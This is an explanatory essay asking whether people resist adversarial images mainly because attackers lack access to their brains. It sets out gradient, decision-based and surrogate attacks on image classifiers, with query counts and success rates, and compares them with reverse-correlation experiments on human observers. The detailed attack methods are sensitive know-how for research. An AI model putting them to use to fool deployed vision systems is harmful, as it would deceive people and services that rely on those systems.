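# Does limited access explain why people resist adversarial images?

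## What an attacker can do to a network and cannot do to a person

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a system classifies it wrongly. In the standard illustration, the pixels in a photograph of a panda are shifted by less than one percent of the brightness range, in a computed pattern. An image-recognition network then labels the picture a gibbon, while people still see a panda. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits two research groups with independently finding an effective way to compute such patterns in 2013. Defences have improved since then but have not solved the problem. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) studies four networks trained specifically to resist attack. They label 71 to 80% of ordinary photographs correctly, but 42 to 62% when an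 attacker may shift every pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range, about 1.6%.

No one has shown anything comparable for people. Some experimenters have shifted viewers' answers with perturbed images, but Elsayed (2021), in *Adversarial examples for humans*, a talk on two such experiments, called the effects very small next to those on models. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write that networks are "still nowhere near as robust as human vision", but the evidence supports only the weaker claim they make in the same sentence, that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. It does not show that human vision is inherently more robust, because no one has attacked a person with comparable tools. Whoever altered the panda worked from a complete description of the network, and no one has such a description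 of anybody's brain.

### The definition, and what "small" means

An attacker starts with an image x that the system under attack, f, correctly labels l. An untargeted attack succeeds if adding a change δ to the image produces any wrong label, so that f(x + δ) ≠ l. A targeted attack succeeds only if the change produces a specific wrong label t that the attacker chose in advance, so that f(x + δ) = t. In both cases, δ must stay within a perturbation budget ε, written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, apply this definition to both networks and people.

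In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) count as a mistake any answer that differs from the label people gave the clean image. They assume that the change is too small to have altered what the picture really shows, which becomes less certain as larger changes are allowed. They reject two common misreadings of "adversarial example" that would rule out human error by definition. The first requires the change to be invisible, so no person could be fooled, because a change that alters what someone sees is for that reason visible. The second defines an adversarial example as an image on which a system departs from human judgement, so people could never be wrong.

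Researchers measure the budget in two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The L2 norm measures the size of the whole change, and is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these networks, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If every value changes by the full ε, the L2 norm is ε × √150,528, or about 388ε. Dividing an L2 norm by 388 gives the average (root-mean-square) change per value.

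| Budget, for a 224×224×3 image scaled 0 to 1 | Largest change to one value | Average change per value | L2 norm of the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 2/255 | 0.8% | at most 0.8% | at most 3.0 |
| L-infinity 0.01 | 1% | at most 1% | at most 3.9 |
| L-infinity 4/255 | 1.6% | at most 1.6% | at most 6.1 |
| L-infinity 32/255 | 12.5% | at most 12.5% | at most 48.7 |
| L2 of 1.73 | up to 100% | 0.45% | 1.73 |
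| L2 of 10 | up to 100% | 2.6% | 10 |
| L2 of 30 | up to 100% | 7.7% | 30 |

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* that turning one pixel from black to white takes an L2 norm of 1.73. An attacker can use the same L2 budget to make a single white dot or a faint haze over the entire picture. The conversion from an L-infinity budget to an L2 budget depends on image size, because the same L-infinity budget allows a smaller L2 change on a smaller image.

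### How many small changes make a large one

A simple classifier might multiply each of the 150,528 values by a fixed weight, add up the results, and answer "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, an attacker who can read them can raise each value by 0.01 where the weight is positive and lower it by 0.01 where the weight is negative. Each change adds about 0.0001 to the total and none of them cancel, so the total rises by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. If ordinary dog pictures score a few points below zero, the classifier will now label all of them "cat". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that, with n values and an average weight size of m, changing each value by ε in this way shifts the score by εmn. The shift therefore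 grows with the size of the image, even when ε stays the same.

If the attacker instead flips a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each value, about half the changes push the total the wrong way and nearly everything cancels. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.04. This effect is almost 400 times smaller, even though each change is the same size as before.

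The list of weights is this classifier's gradient, the direction in input space in which a small change alters the output most. A deep network's gradient differs from image to image because the network is not a simple weighted sum. But anyone who has a copy of the network can compute the gradient in one backward pass, and over short distances the network behaves enough like a weighted sum for the same attack to work. The "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues changes each input value by ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Against a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The ε used was large, at 0.25, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can easily read the altered ones. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time.

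The fact that people can recognize a cat through television static is almost no evidence of how they would do against the worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with noise that randomly added or subtracted ε at every pixel, and it still misclassified 86% of the images they had altered along the gradient. Guo and colleagues, who record from monkey neurons, think neuroscientists had underestimated how sensitive neurons are to small changes because random perturbations are unlikely to come near the worst one in the hours that an experiment lasts.

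### What the attacker gets to see

NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can therefore compute its gradient. A black-box attacker may only be able to make queries, each of which consists of showing the target one input and observing its response. In a score-based attack, the target returns its confidence in each label, so the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the confidences change. In a decision-based, or hard-label, attack, the attacker sees only the final answer.

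Until 2017 nobody had made this work on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) did so in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, with a method called the Boundary Attack. The attacker starts from an image that already gets a wrong label, which can be pure static, and takes small random steps that bring it closer to the original photograph. The attacker queries the network after each step, keeps the step if the label is still wrong, and undoes it otherwise. The image moves along the border between right and wrong labels until it looks like the original. On ResNet-50, a standard network, the median squared change per value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for two strong gradient attacks.

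So withholding the gradient does not protect a network. The Boundary Attack instead needs many answers that the attacker can trust. If the attacker is wrongly told even once that an image is still misclassified, the attack continues from an image it should have rejected.

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, a differentiable stand-in, and applies it unchanged to the target. This often works between networks because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. Against a person, success depends on how good the surrogate is, and the available ones are only moderately good. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which two robustified networks (networks trained on adversarial examples so that small perturbations affect them less) confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network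 matched people's choices about half the time, which largely follows from the design, since every choice matched exactly one network of the pair. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the images. They matched individual viewers on 67% of trials, while viewers matched one another on 81%.

### What is missing when the target is a person

A person in front of a screen is at best a hard-label target. Experimenters can also ask for confidence, as Reznik and colleagues did, but "certain", "hesitating" and "guessing" are much less precise than a probability with many decimal places. Wichmann and Geirhos add that human perception "is stochastic, sequence dependent and does not provide gradients". Because of these three obstacles and two others, an attacker of a person lacks the following.

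1. Gradients. Nobody can read off the strengths of the connections in a living human brain, let alone run a backward pass through them.
2. Cheap queries. In the experiment of Elsayed and colleagues one trial took about three seconds, most of it waiting for the response, and each subject completed between 140 and 950. A graphics processor can label that many images in a few seconds. The raw number is less hopeless than it looks, since NIST puts the leanest recent black-box attacks at under 1,000 queries, but those attackers got clean answers.
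3. Noise-free answers. A network ordinarily gives the same output each time it receives the same image. A person may press "cat" the first time and "dog" the second. Psychologists call this variation internal noise.
4. A state that the attacker can reset. Every query to a network can start from the identical condition. People carry the last trial into the next one: recent images and answers pull on the current judgement (serial dependence), and someone who has just seen the clean photograph knows what the odd-looking one is. Guo and colleagues shuffled their images so that a clean picture and its perturbed twin came 25 minutes apart on average, which made it unlikely that adaptation to the first could explain the response to the second.
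5. A stationary target. Over an hour people learn, tire and change their strategy, so an attack that needs thousands of answers ends on a somewhat different observer from the one it started on. Nor can the attacker switch to a fresh copy. The next volunteer is another person, with other borders between categories.

### Two explanations

The access explanation is the view that people seem robust mainly because attackers cannot measure, repeatedly test or reset them as they can a network. Its best support is the history of network defences. NIST describes how researchers kept publishing defences that withstood weak attackers but failed against stronger ones; one team got around 13 of them. Security engineers have a rule for this, Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system's safety should not depend on the attacker's ignorance of how it works.

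According to the representation explanation, people are robust because they recognize things by features that small changes cannot alter. For Wichmann and Geirhos, that feature is shape. They cite an experiment with composite pictures, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People almost always answered "cat", while networks trained on ImageNet favored the texture in 57 to 83% of cases, depending on the network. Changing every pixel by one percent does not move the outline in the picture, but the brain has to compute outlines from light on the retina, through several stages of neurons, and an attacker would only have to disrupt that computation. The preference for shape therefore makes the representation explanation plausible but does not establish it.

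Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometrical explanation of adversarial images. The inputs that a standard ImageNet network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence form a region that extends along more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions of image space, and much of it looks like static. Photographs of any one class vary along only about 20 dimensions. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every picture, so a small change is enough to move any picture of a dog into the "cat" region. In a simplified model with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance from a random point to such a region drops from about 500 to about 50 as the region goes from few dimensions to all of them. Across 18 real networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions.

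This account of networks is persuasive, but the comparison with people is flawed because researchers don't have the same access to a person. Salvatore and colleagues mapped the networks' regions by starting from static and following the gradient until the network classified the image with high confidence. The figure of 20 for people comes from collections of natural photographs, so it doesn't measure how many strange images, unlike any photograph ever taken, a person would confidently call a cat. There may be very few, but nobody knows because nobody has run the same search on a person.

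The two explanations predict different results as access improves, whether through better surrogates, more trials or less noise. If the access explanation is right, each improvement should let the attacker achieve more with the same budget, or as much with a smaller one, until people look about as fragile as networks. Guo and colleagues found such a gain in monkey neurons. Over four days of refining the surrogate, the change in the neurons' responses produced by the same tiny budget became 2.7 times as large. If the representation explanation is right, the gains should level off early, and the images that do change people's judgments should visibly contain what people report seeing. Both explanations allow for early gains, so the test is where the gains level off, which could well be somewhere between the two predictions. Robustified networks already fall in between, since an attacker with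 full gradients still breaks them on many images but needs a bigger budget than for an ordinary network.

Elsayed and colleagues raised two possibilities in 2018. Viewers with unlimited time might be fundamentally more robust, or they might be "highly vulnerable" to attacks that do not transfer from networks because the architectures are so different. Sohl-Dickstein, a member of that team, worries about something close to the second possibility. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), he expects to be helpless against video, audio and text generated for one particular brain.

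### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos have stated the representation explanation in a form that an experiment could refute. Using a perturbation of at most ε = 0.01 in the L-infinity norm, they made ResNet-50 label a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, whichever they chose. Their crocodile conjecture is that no perturbation of that size will make a person see a crocodile. They concede that, strictly speaking, nobody knows, and they would change their minds if such a perturbation made an observer answer "crocodile" under certain conditions. The observer must choose between "banana" and "crocodile", look straight at the image so that it falls on the fovea (the sharp centre of vision), and have at least 100 to 200 milliseconds to view it. They do not say how often the observer has to answer "crocodile", which an experiment would need to specify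 because people sometimes press the wrong key.

The terms are strict because people make many visual errors, and writers have called many of them adversarial. Wichmann and Geirhos exclude three kinds of image. Hard images are unaltered photographs that observers often get wrong. Ambiguous images, like the drawing that is both a duck and a rabbit, support two readings from the outset. Visual illusions such as the Necker cube, a wire-frame box that flips between two orientations, depend on one particular arrangement of lines. Adversarial examples are alarming in networks because an attacker can start from any image and choose any target class. The requirements for viewing time and an unrelated pair of classes also exclude experiments that flash a cat or a dog for about 65 milliseconds, when people are error-prone anyway.

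These exclusions seem right, but the conjecture is stricter than the definition it rests on. A single cat photograph that people call a dog after a one-percent change would be an adversarial example for humans under that definition, whether or not similar changes could make them call it a banana or a crocodile. So the conjecture could be true even if people had some adversarial examples, just fewer and less flexible ones than networks have.

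Wichmann and Geirhos argue that because only networks are *known* to be vulnerable, networks and people must process images in importantly different ways. That follows only if someone has searched for human adversarial examples about as thoroughly as researchers have searched for the network kind. One success at the crocodile test would refute the conjecture, but how much a failure supports it depends on how thorough the search was. In an ordinary 8-bit image, a budget of 0.01 leaves about five possible settings for each of the 150,528 values, which makes roughly 10 to the power of 105,000 candidate pictures. An attacker can use a network's gradient to find the pictures that fool it, but without a gradient for a person, the attacker can only show a volunteer perhaps a thousand candidates in an afternoon.

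## How many yes-or-no answers an attack needs

A thousand candidates picked blindly would almost certainly fail, but in a decision-based attack the attacker uses the earlier answers to choose each new image. Over nine years, researchers have reduced the number of answers such attacks need, and some now need fewer than a volunteer can give in an hour. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) write in *PopSkipJump* that these attacks work on anything an attacker can query often enough, "in principle, even humans".

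### From a random walk to an estimated gradient

In each move of the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, the attacker first steps sideways, keeping the same distance from the original photograph. If the label is still wrong, the attacker then takes a small step towards the photograph. The attacker shortens the sideways steps if far fewer than half of them keep the wrong label and lengthens them otherwise, because a success rate of about half means the steps are short enough for the border to look flat. The attack ends when the steps towards the photograph have shrunk to almost nothing. The method is simple, but according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a good result may take hundreds of thousands of steps.

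Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, blame part of the waste on the rejected steps. A step that lands back on the correct label is evidence of which way the border lies, and the Boundary Attack makes no use of it. Their own attack, HopSkipJump, uses both kinds of answer to estimate the gradient:

1. Start from an image that the network labels wrongly. For an untargeted attack, this can be the original photograph mixed with static. For a targeted attack, it is a photograph of the target class.
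2. Search for the border. Query the image halfway between this one and the original. If its label is wrong, the border lies in the half nearer the original, and otherwise in the other half. Each query halves the gap, and for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels the stopping rule allows about 26 halvings.
3. Probe. Add a tiny random nudge to the border image, query the result and return to the border image. Do this 100 times in the first round and more often in later rounds.
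4. Average. Add up the nudges that left the label wrong and subtract the ones that made it right. The total points roughly along the gradient, towards the wrong-label region.
5. Step in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and go back to the second stage. From the new position, the line to the original usually meets the border closer to the original than before.

About five rounds fit into 1,000 queries. Chen and colleagues ran both attacks on ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet photographs, accepting any wrong label. HopSkipJump's median perturbation had an L2 norm of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. These norms correspond to average changes of 2.5%, 0.6% and 0.2% of the brightness range. The Boundary Attack had reduced its perturbation only slightly by 5,000 queries, with medians of 36.86, 31.95 and 2.71 at the same three points.

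An experimenter could not use HopSkipJump on a person as published, because its nudges are too small to display. When the current image is at an L2 distance of 50 from the original, a nudge changes each pixel value by about a millionth of the brightness range, thousands of times less than one step on an ordinary 8-bit screen. This looks fixable, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found, on small images, that the nudges could be several orders of magnitude larger with little effect on the outcome.

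### What a thousand answers are worth

The quality of the estimated gradient depends on the number of answers, n, and the number of values in the image, d. The usual measure of quality is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose that the border is locally flat, that the attacker is exactly on it, and that each nudge has an independent random component, with a standard deviation of 1, along every direction in image space. From one answer the attacker learns only whether the nudge's component along the gradient was positive or negative. After the attacker has reversed the negative ones, each nudge contributes √(2/π), or about 0.8, along the gradient on average, and n nudges contribute 0.8n. Along any other direction, the contributions are positive as often as negative, so they mostly cancel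 and leave about √n. But there are d − 1 of these other directions, and together their leftovers have a length of √(n(d − 1)). Comparing the two lengths gives the formula that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use:

expected cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/(nα²)), with α² = 2/π ≈ 0.64 if the answers contain no noise.

Noise makes α smaller, so the attacker needs more answers for the same cosine. The noise-free values are as follows.

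| Noise-free answers | Cosine, all 150,528 dimensions | Cosine, 9,408 dimensions | Cosine, 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 79,000 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Getting ten times as many answers raises a low cosine only about threefold, and reaching a cosine of 0.9 in the full image space would take about a million answers.

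The right-hand columns show the results if the attacker changes the image in fewer ways, for example by altering coarse patches of colour instead of single pixels. The cosines in these columns refer only to the part of the gradient that these changes can express. If a 1,000-dimensional subspace contains a fraction f of the gradient's length, 1,000 answers give a cosine of 0.62f with the full gradient, so the restriction helps only if f is above about 0.1. A subspace chosen at random would have an f of about 0.08, so the attacker needs some idea of which changes the target is sensitive to.

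### Why a poor estimate is often good enough

A cosine of 0.06 is about 30 times what a single random direction achieves. If the border is flat and the shortest perturbation that crosses it has length D, a perturbation whose direction has a cosine of c with the gradient crosses it at length D/c. With 1,000 answers, the attacker therefore needs a perturbation about 15 times as long as the shortest one, and with 10,000 answers, about 5 times as long.

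An attacker can tolerate that against an ordinary network because the shortest perturbations are so small. The Boundary Attack's final median on ResNet-50 is an L2 norm of only about 0.12. Fifteen times that is 1.9, which is still less than an L-infinity budget of 2/255 permits. The flat-border calculation is too optimistic, though it becomes more accurate as the attack gets closer to the photograph. It predicts norms of 1.9, 0.85 and 0.44 after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 answers, where HopSkipJump achieved 9.75, 2.30 and 0.84. The early gap presumably arises because HopSkipJump starts far from the photograph, where the border curves, and must use its first rounds to get closer.

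The answers from earlier rounds also help in later ones. Each round's estimate has a small correct component, which points roughly the same way every time, and an error, which points in a new random direction. Over many rounds, the correct components add up and the errors partly cancel. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) exploits this with momentum, a running record of past estimates that influences each new step.

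The attacker also doesn't need the right sign for every pixel. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which recovering the signs of the top 20 to 30% of the gradient's components was enough to fool networks on more than 70% of images.

All of this depends on how close the border is to the photograph. If the border were ten times further away, the same answers would yield a perturbation ten times as large, which might visibly change what the picture shows. Query counts measured on fragile networks don't directly apply to people, because the number of answers an attack on a person needs depends partly on how robust the person is, and that is still in dispute.

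### How current attacks save queries

Xu and colleagues treat the attack as a search for the direction in which the label changes at the shortest distance from the photograph. The attacker can check whether a slightly different direction is better with one query at the current distance. They combine momentum with two other ways to reduce the number of queries, one of which is to change the image only within a subspace of 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 dimensions, the middle column of the table above.

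The other approach is to use gradients from surrogate models. The attacker tries the surrogate's gradient on the target as another candidate direction and weights it by how much it helps. By the formula, a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's is as useful as about 2,400 noise-free answers in the full image space, and one with a cosine of 0.2 is as useful as about 10,000. A bad surrogate wastes only the few queries needed to test it.

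The table gives results for attacks on the Swin Transformer, a more recent design than ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. ConViT, one of the surrogates, is also a transformer. The figures are mean L2 norms, which a few images that need large changes can raise, so they are not comparable with the medians of Chen and colleagues.

| Attack on the Swin Transformer | Any wrong label, 2,000 queries | Any wrong label, 10,000 | Chosen label, 2,000 | Chosen label, 20,000 |
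|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 45.86 | 10.64 | 50.96 | 12.75 |
| Momentum only | 41.91 | 7.21 | 38.85 | 6.96 |
| Momentum and subspace | 23.04 | 3.99 | 34.77 | 3.79 |
| Momentum and ResNet-50 as surrogate | 29.26 | 5.01 | 38.01 | 7.29 |
| Momentum, ResNet-50 and ConViT as surrogates | 12.73 | 3.23 | 36.53 | 6.90 |

With both surrogates, the untargeted attack did almost as well in 2,000 queries as HopSkipJump did in 10,000. Most of the benefit came from adding ConViT, the surrogate that resembles the target. Against CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, the same two surrogates raised the success rate within 2,000 queries from 16% to 49%. Surrogates made almost no difference when the attacker had to produce one chosen label.

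Liu and colleagues reduce the count much further by starting from a better guess. They change every value by the same amount, up or down, so the attacker only has to choose a pattern of signs. The first pattern, which requires no queries, is random noise in small square blocks. The noise is strongest at the spatial frequencies where the photograph varies most, because networks tend to be sensitive there. The attacker then flips the signs of whole groups of pixels and keeps the flips that allow a smaller change. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, this fooled ResNet-50 on 55% of photographs within 50 queries, 66% within 100 and 97.5% within 1,000. Fooling Google's commercial image-labelling service took about 20 queries per picture.

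These numbers are so low partly because the first guess is nearly good enough. On ResNet-50, it changed the label at a median L-infinity size of 0.069, whereas ordinary random noise needed more than 0.3. Blocky noise is a known weakness of networks, and an attacker targeting a person would need to know a comparable human weakness to start so well. The budget is also large, at five times what the crocodile conjecture allows. Against a robustified ImageNet network, the same attack succeeded on only about half of the photographs within 1,000 queries.

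Targeted attacks still need many queries, because most directions never reach the chosen class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) helps the attacker by starting from altered versions of a real photograph of the target class. On ImageNet it still needed an L-infinity budget of 0.2, and with that budget it succeeded on 24.6% of images within 1,000 queries and 40.2% within 5,000. Giving the attacker 30 photographs of the target class instead of one raised these rates to 50.9% and 77.4%. Robust training made a bigger difference than any of these refinements. On small images, with a budget of 0.03, the attack reached its chosen label within 5,000 queries 81% of the time on an ordinary ResNet-50, but only 5.7% on a robustly trained one.

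### What a person can supply

According to Chen and colleagues, Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. A person would need about an hour to answer that many. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023), participants saw three images for 800 milliseconds and had another 1,200 to pick the odd one out. At that rate, a person could complete 1,800 trials an hour without breaks, though participants could rest after every 100. The three-second trials of Elsayed and colleagues would allow 1,200 an hour.

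Few experimenters ask one person for that many answers. The odd-one-out experiment collected 16,800 trials from 32 people, an average of 525 each. In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026), each participant in the main task judged 300 pictures as duck or rabbit. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) deliberately tested few people with many trials each. Observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. The 90 observers completed 85,120 trials, or about 950 each.

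That total is more than the 79,000 answers that would give an attacker a cosine of 0.5 in the full image space. But the answers came from 90 people, each with a different border, who were looking at pictures from 17 collections. If the average observer's answers were all used on one border point of one photograph, they would give a cosine of about 0.06.

The next table converts the attackers' query counts into the time a volunteer would need to answer them, at three seconds an answer and without breaks. It assumes the volunteer is exactly as fragile as the network and never answers inconsistently.

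| Attack and target | Answers | Result on the network | Time with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ResNet-50, any wrong label | 100 | 66% success at L-infinity 0.05 | 5 minutes |
| The same | 1,000 | 97.5% success at L-infinity 0.05 | 50 minutes |
| HopSkipJump, ResNet-50, any wrong label | 1,000 | median L2 of 9.75 | 50 minutes |
| Xu and colleagues with two surrogates, Swin Transformer, any wrong label | 2,000 | mean L2 of 12.73 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
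| HopSkipJump, ResNet-50, any wrong label | 5,000 | median L2 of 2.30 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Yuan and colleagues, DenseNet-121, chosen label | 5,000 | 40.2% success at L-infinity 0.2 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| HopSkipJump, ResNet-50, chosen label | 20,000 | median L-infinity of 0.091 | 17 hours |
| Boundary Attack, high-quality result | 100,000 or more | close to the best gradient attacks | 83 hours or more |

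Judging only by the number of answers, the attack of Liu and colleagues and a coarse run of HopSkipJump would each fit into a single session. The surrogate-assisted attack of Xu and colleagues would take one long session or two short ones. The runs of 5,000 answers would need several visits, even without allowing for fatigue. Twenty thousand answers would be about twenty times what the average observer gave in the study by Geirhos and colleagues, and the Boundary Attack would need too many to be practical.

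So a shortage of trials alone would not stop an experimenter with a suitable first guess and consistent answers from finding a fragility like ResNet-50's. This weakens the part of the access explanation that relies on slow queries. It does much less to rule out a fragility like that of a robustified network, which an attack finds only about half the time even with 1,000 perfect answers.

The crocodile conjecture is much harder to test this way. It concerns a chosen label at an L-infinity budget of 0.01, which Chen and colleagues note is about the size a standard gradient attack reaches on ImageNet. When HopSkipJump aimed for a chosen label on ResNet-50, its median perturbation was 0.329 after 1,000 queries and 0.091 after 20,000. Xu and colleagues' best targeted attack came closer. Its mean L2 norm after 20,000 queries was 3.79, about the most that a budget of 0.01 permits, although the attack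 didn't limit the change to any single value. After 2,000 queries the norm was still nine times as large. Offering only "banana" and "crocodile" would make the task somewhat easier, since "crocodile" would no longer have to outscore 998 other labels. Even so, ResNet-50 would probably withstand a 1,000-query attack of this kind, although Wichmann and Geirhos did use its gradient to change its answer from bananas to a crocodile. A person withstanding such an attack would therefore be almost no evidence for the conjecture.

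## Estimating an observer's gradient from random noise

Vision scientists were estimating people's gradients from yes-or-no answers decades before anyone attacked a network this way. They wanted to know which parts of an image a person relies on to make a judgement. In their method, reverse correlation, the experimenter adds fresh random noise to a stimulus on every trial and records whether the person says "yes" or "no". At the end, the experimenter subtracts the average noise on "no" trials from the average noise on "yes" trials. The result is a classification image, a map of how each pixel affects the decision.

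The method started in hearing research. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, recalls that in 1965 he taped the noise in a tone-detection experiment to find out what in it made listeners report a tone. The tones were so faint that he could find no trace of them on the tapes. He got results only after he narrowed the band of noise, played each tape repeatedly to average out the listener's inconsistency, and reduced each sound to one number, the energy near the tone's frequency. Repeating stimuli and reducing the number of dimensions are still the main remedies when a map is too noisy to interpret.

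### Why the average recovers the weights

Suppose an observer gives each pixel a fixed weight, with w as the list of weights, adds up the weighted pixels, and says "yes" if the total exceeds some criterion. The experimenter adds white noise, an independent random value for each pixel drawn from the same bell curve.

Any noise pattern has a part that points along w and a remainder at right angles to w. The remainder raises the observer's total at some pixels and lowers it by exactly as much at others, so only the part along w can affect the answer. White noise has no preferred direction, which makes the two parts independent. A "yes" is therefore evidence about the part along w and no evidence at all about the remainder. Over many "yes" trials the remainder averages out to zero, and a positive multiple of w is left. Over many "no" trials, a negative multiple is left:

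average noise on "yes" trials → k₁w

average noise on "no" trials → −k₀w

difference → (k₁ + k₀)w

Ahumada shows that k = aφ(z)/p for an answer that the observer gives with probability p, when w is scaled to length 1 and the noise to a standard deviation of 1. Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at the observer's criterion, and a² is the share of the variation in the observer's total that comes from the experimenter's noise. The rest comes from internal noise, which lowers a and makes the map fainter but doesn't change its direction. The experimenter can therefore make up for an inconsistent observer by running more trials, whereas a single false answer can derail the Boundary Attack.

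This is the same calculation as the signed average of nudges in a decision-based attack. If half the answers are "yes", the difference between the two averages is exactly twice the signed average. If the split is uneven, the difference is still proportional to the signed average, provided the attacker first subtracts the mean answer from each answer, as HopSkipJump does.

How much each answer reveals about w depends on how close the observer is to the border. In his first visual maps, Ahumada noticed that wrong answers gave a clearer picture than right ones. For an observer who is wrong on 20% of trials, the average noise on those trials lies four times as far along w as the average noise on the other 80%, because only unusual noise overturns the right answer. But if only one answer in a hundred departs from the usual one, each answer gives about a ninth as much information as it would at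 the border, and a photograph that nobody misreads yields no map. Experimenters therefore work with faint signals, ambiguous pictures or a lot of noise.

### What the maps have shown

Ahumada made his first visual map in 1996 by running 1,600 trials on himself. He had to judge whether two short lines, laid end to end, were level or whether the right one was a pixel higher. The left line never moved, so an ideal observer would have looked only at the right one. The smoothed map had weights on both lines, so he had been comparing them, presumably because he was never sure exactly where they were on the screen.

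In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed people plain white noise, and the observers "firmly believed" that they saw the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another. Gosselin and Schyns could use the noise patterns that drew those answers to reconstruct what the observers had been looking for. Discover magazine describes a later experiment in which five volunteers each judged more than 10,000 random black-and-white grids, at about one second per grid. The experimenters had told them that half the grids contained a hidden face. The volunteers reported seeing a face in 44% of them, and were shocked to learn afterwards that there had been none.

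Ten thousand answers in about three hours is far more than the few hundred trials of a typical recognition experiment, so an attacker could learn more from one person than those experiments suggest. The 44% is harder to interpret because the instructions strongly encouraged a figure near half. It may therefore not be a human counterpart to the static that networks confidently label as cats, though it looks like one.

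Experiments with faces usually start from a real picture. In *What surprises the Mona Lisa?*, Skog, Qian and colleagues (2023) showed seven people, including four of the experimenters, a neutral face under heavy noise for half a second and asked whether it expressed surprise. Each participant did 2,004 trials with each of three pictures, which took 3 to 3.5 hours over 18 sessions. The map for the main face, pooled over 14,028 trials, sharpened the contrast between the iris and the white of the eye, so that the eyes looked wider. It had no significant structure at the eyebrows or the mouth, but structure appeared at the mouth when the same people were told to concentrate there. The recovered weights evidently depend on what the person is attending to as well as on how their visual system is built.

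### How many trials a map needs

The formula for the cosine between an estimated and a true gradient also applies to these experiments. The values below are a best case because they assume a linear observer who is always at the border and perfectly consistent. The 50 × 50 images are the same size as those in *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation*, which simulated one of Gosselin and Schyns's observers using a stretched letter S as the template and 1,250 to 20,000 trials.

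| Image and number of answers | Values in the image | Best-case cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 static, 1,250 answers | 2,500 | 0.49 |
| 50 × 50 static, 20,000 answers | 2,500 | 0.91 |
| Skog and colleagues, one participant, 2,004 answers | 16,384 | 0.27 |
| Skog and colleagues, pooled, 14,028 answers | 16,384 | 0.59 |
| Colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, 14,028 answers | 150,528 | 0.24 |

A map can be informative even when its cosine is poor, because a few heavily weighted pixels stand out. Ahumada's results imply that the signal-to-noise ratio at a single pixel is at best about 0.8 times its weight times the square root of the number of trials. If an observer weighted all 16,384 pixels equally, each would have a ratio of about 0.7 after 14,028 trials, and none would be visible. If the observer used only 500 pixels around the eyes, each of those would have a ratio of about 4. People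 seem to fall in between. Skog and colleagues could see eyes in their maps, but their first tests on the raw pixels found nothing significant. The eyes reached significance only after the researchers filtered the maps into bands of different sizes and orientations, roughly as early vision does.

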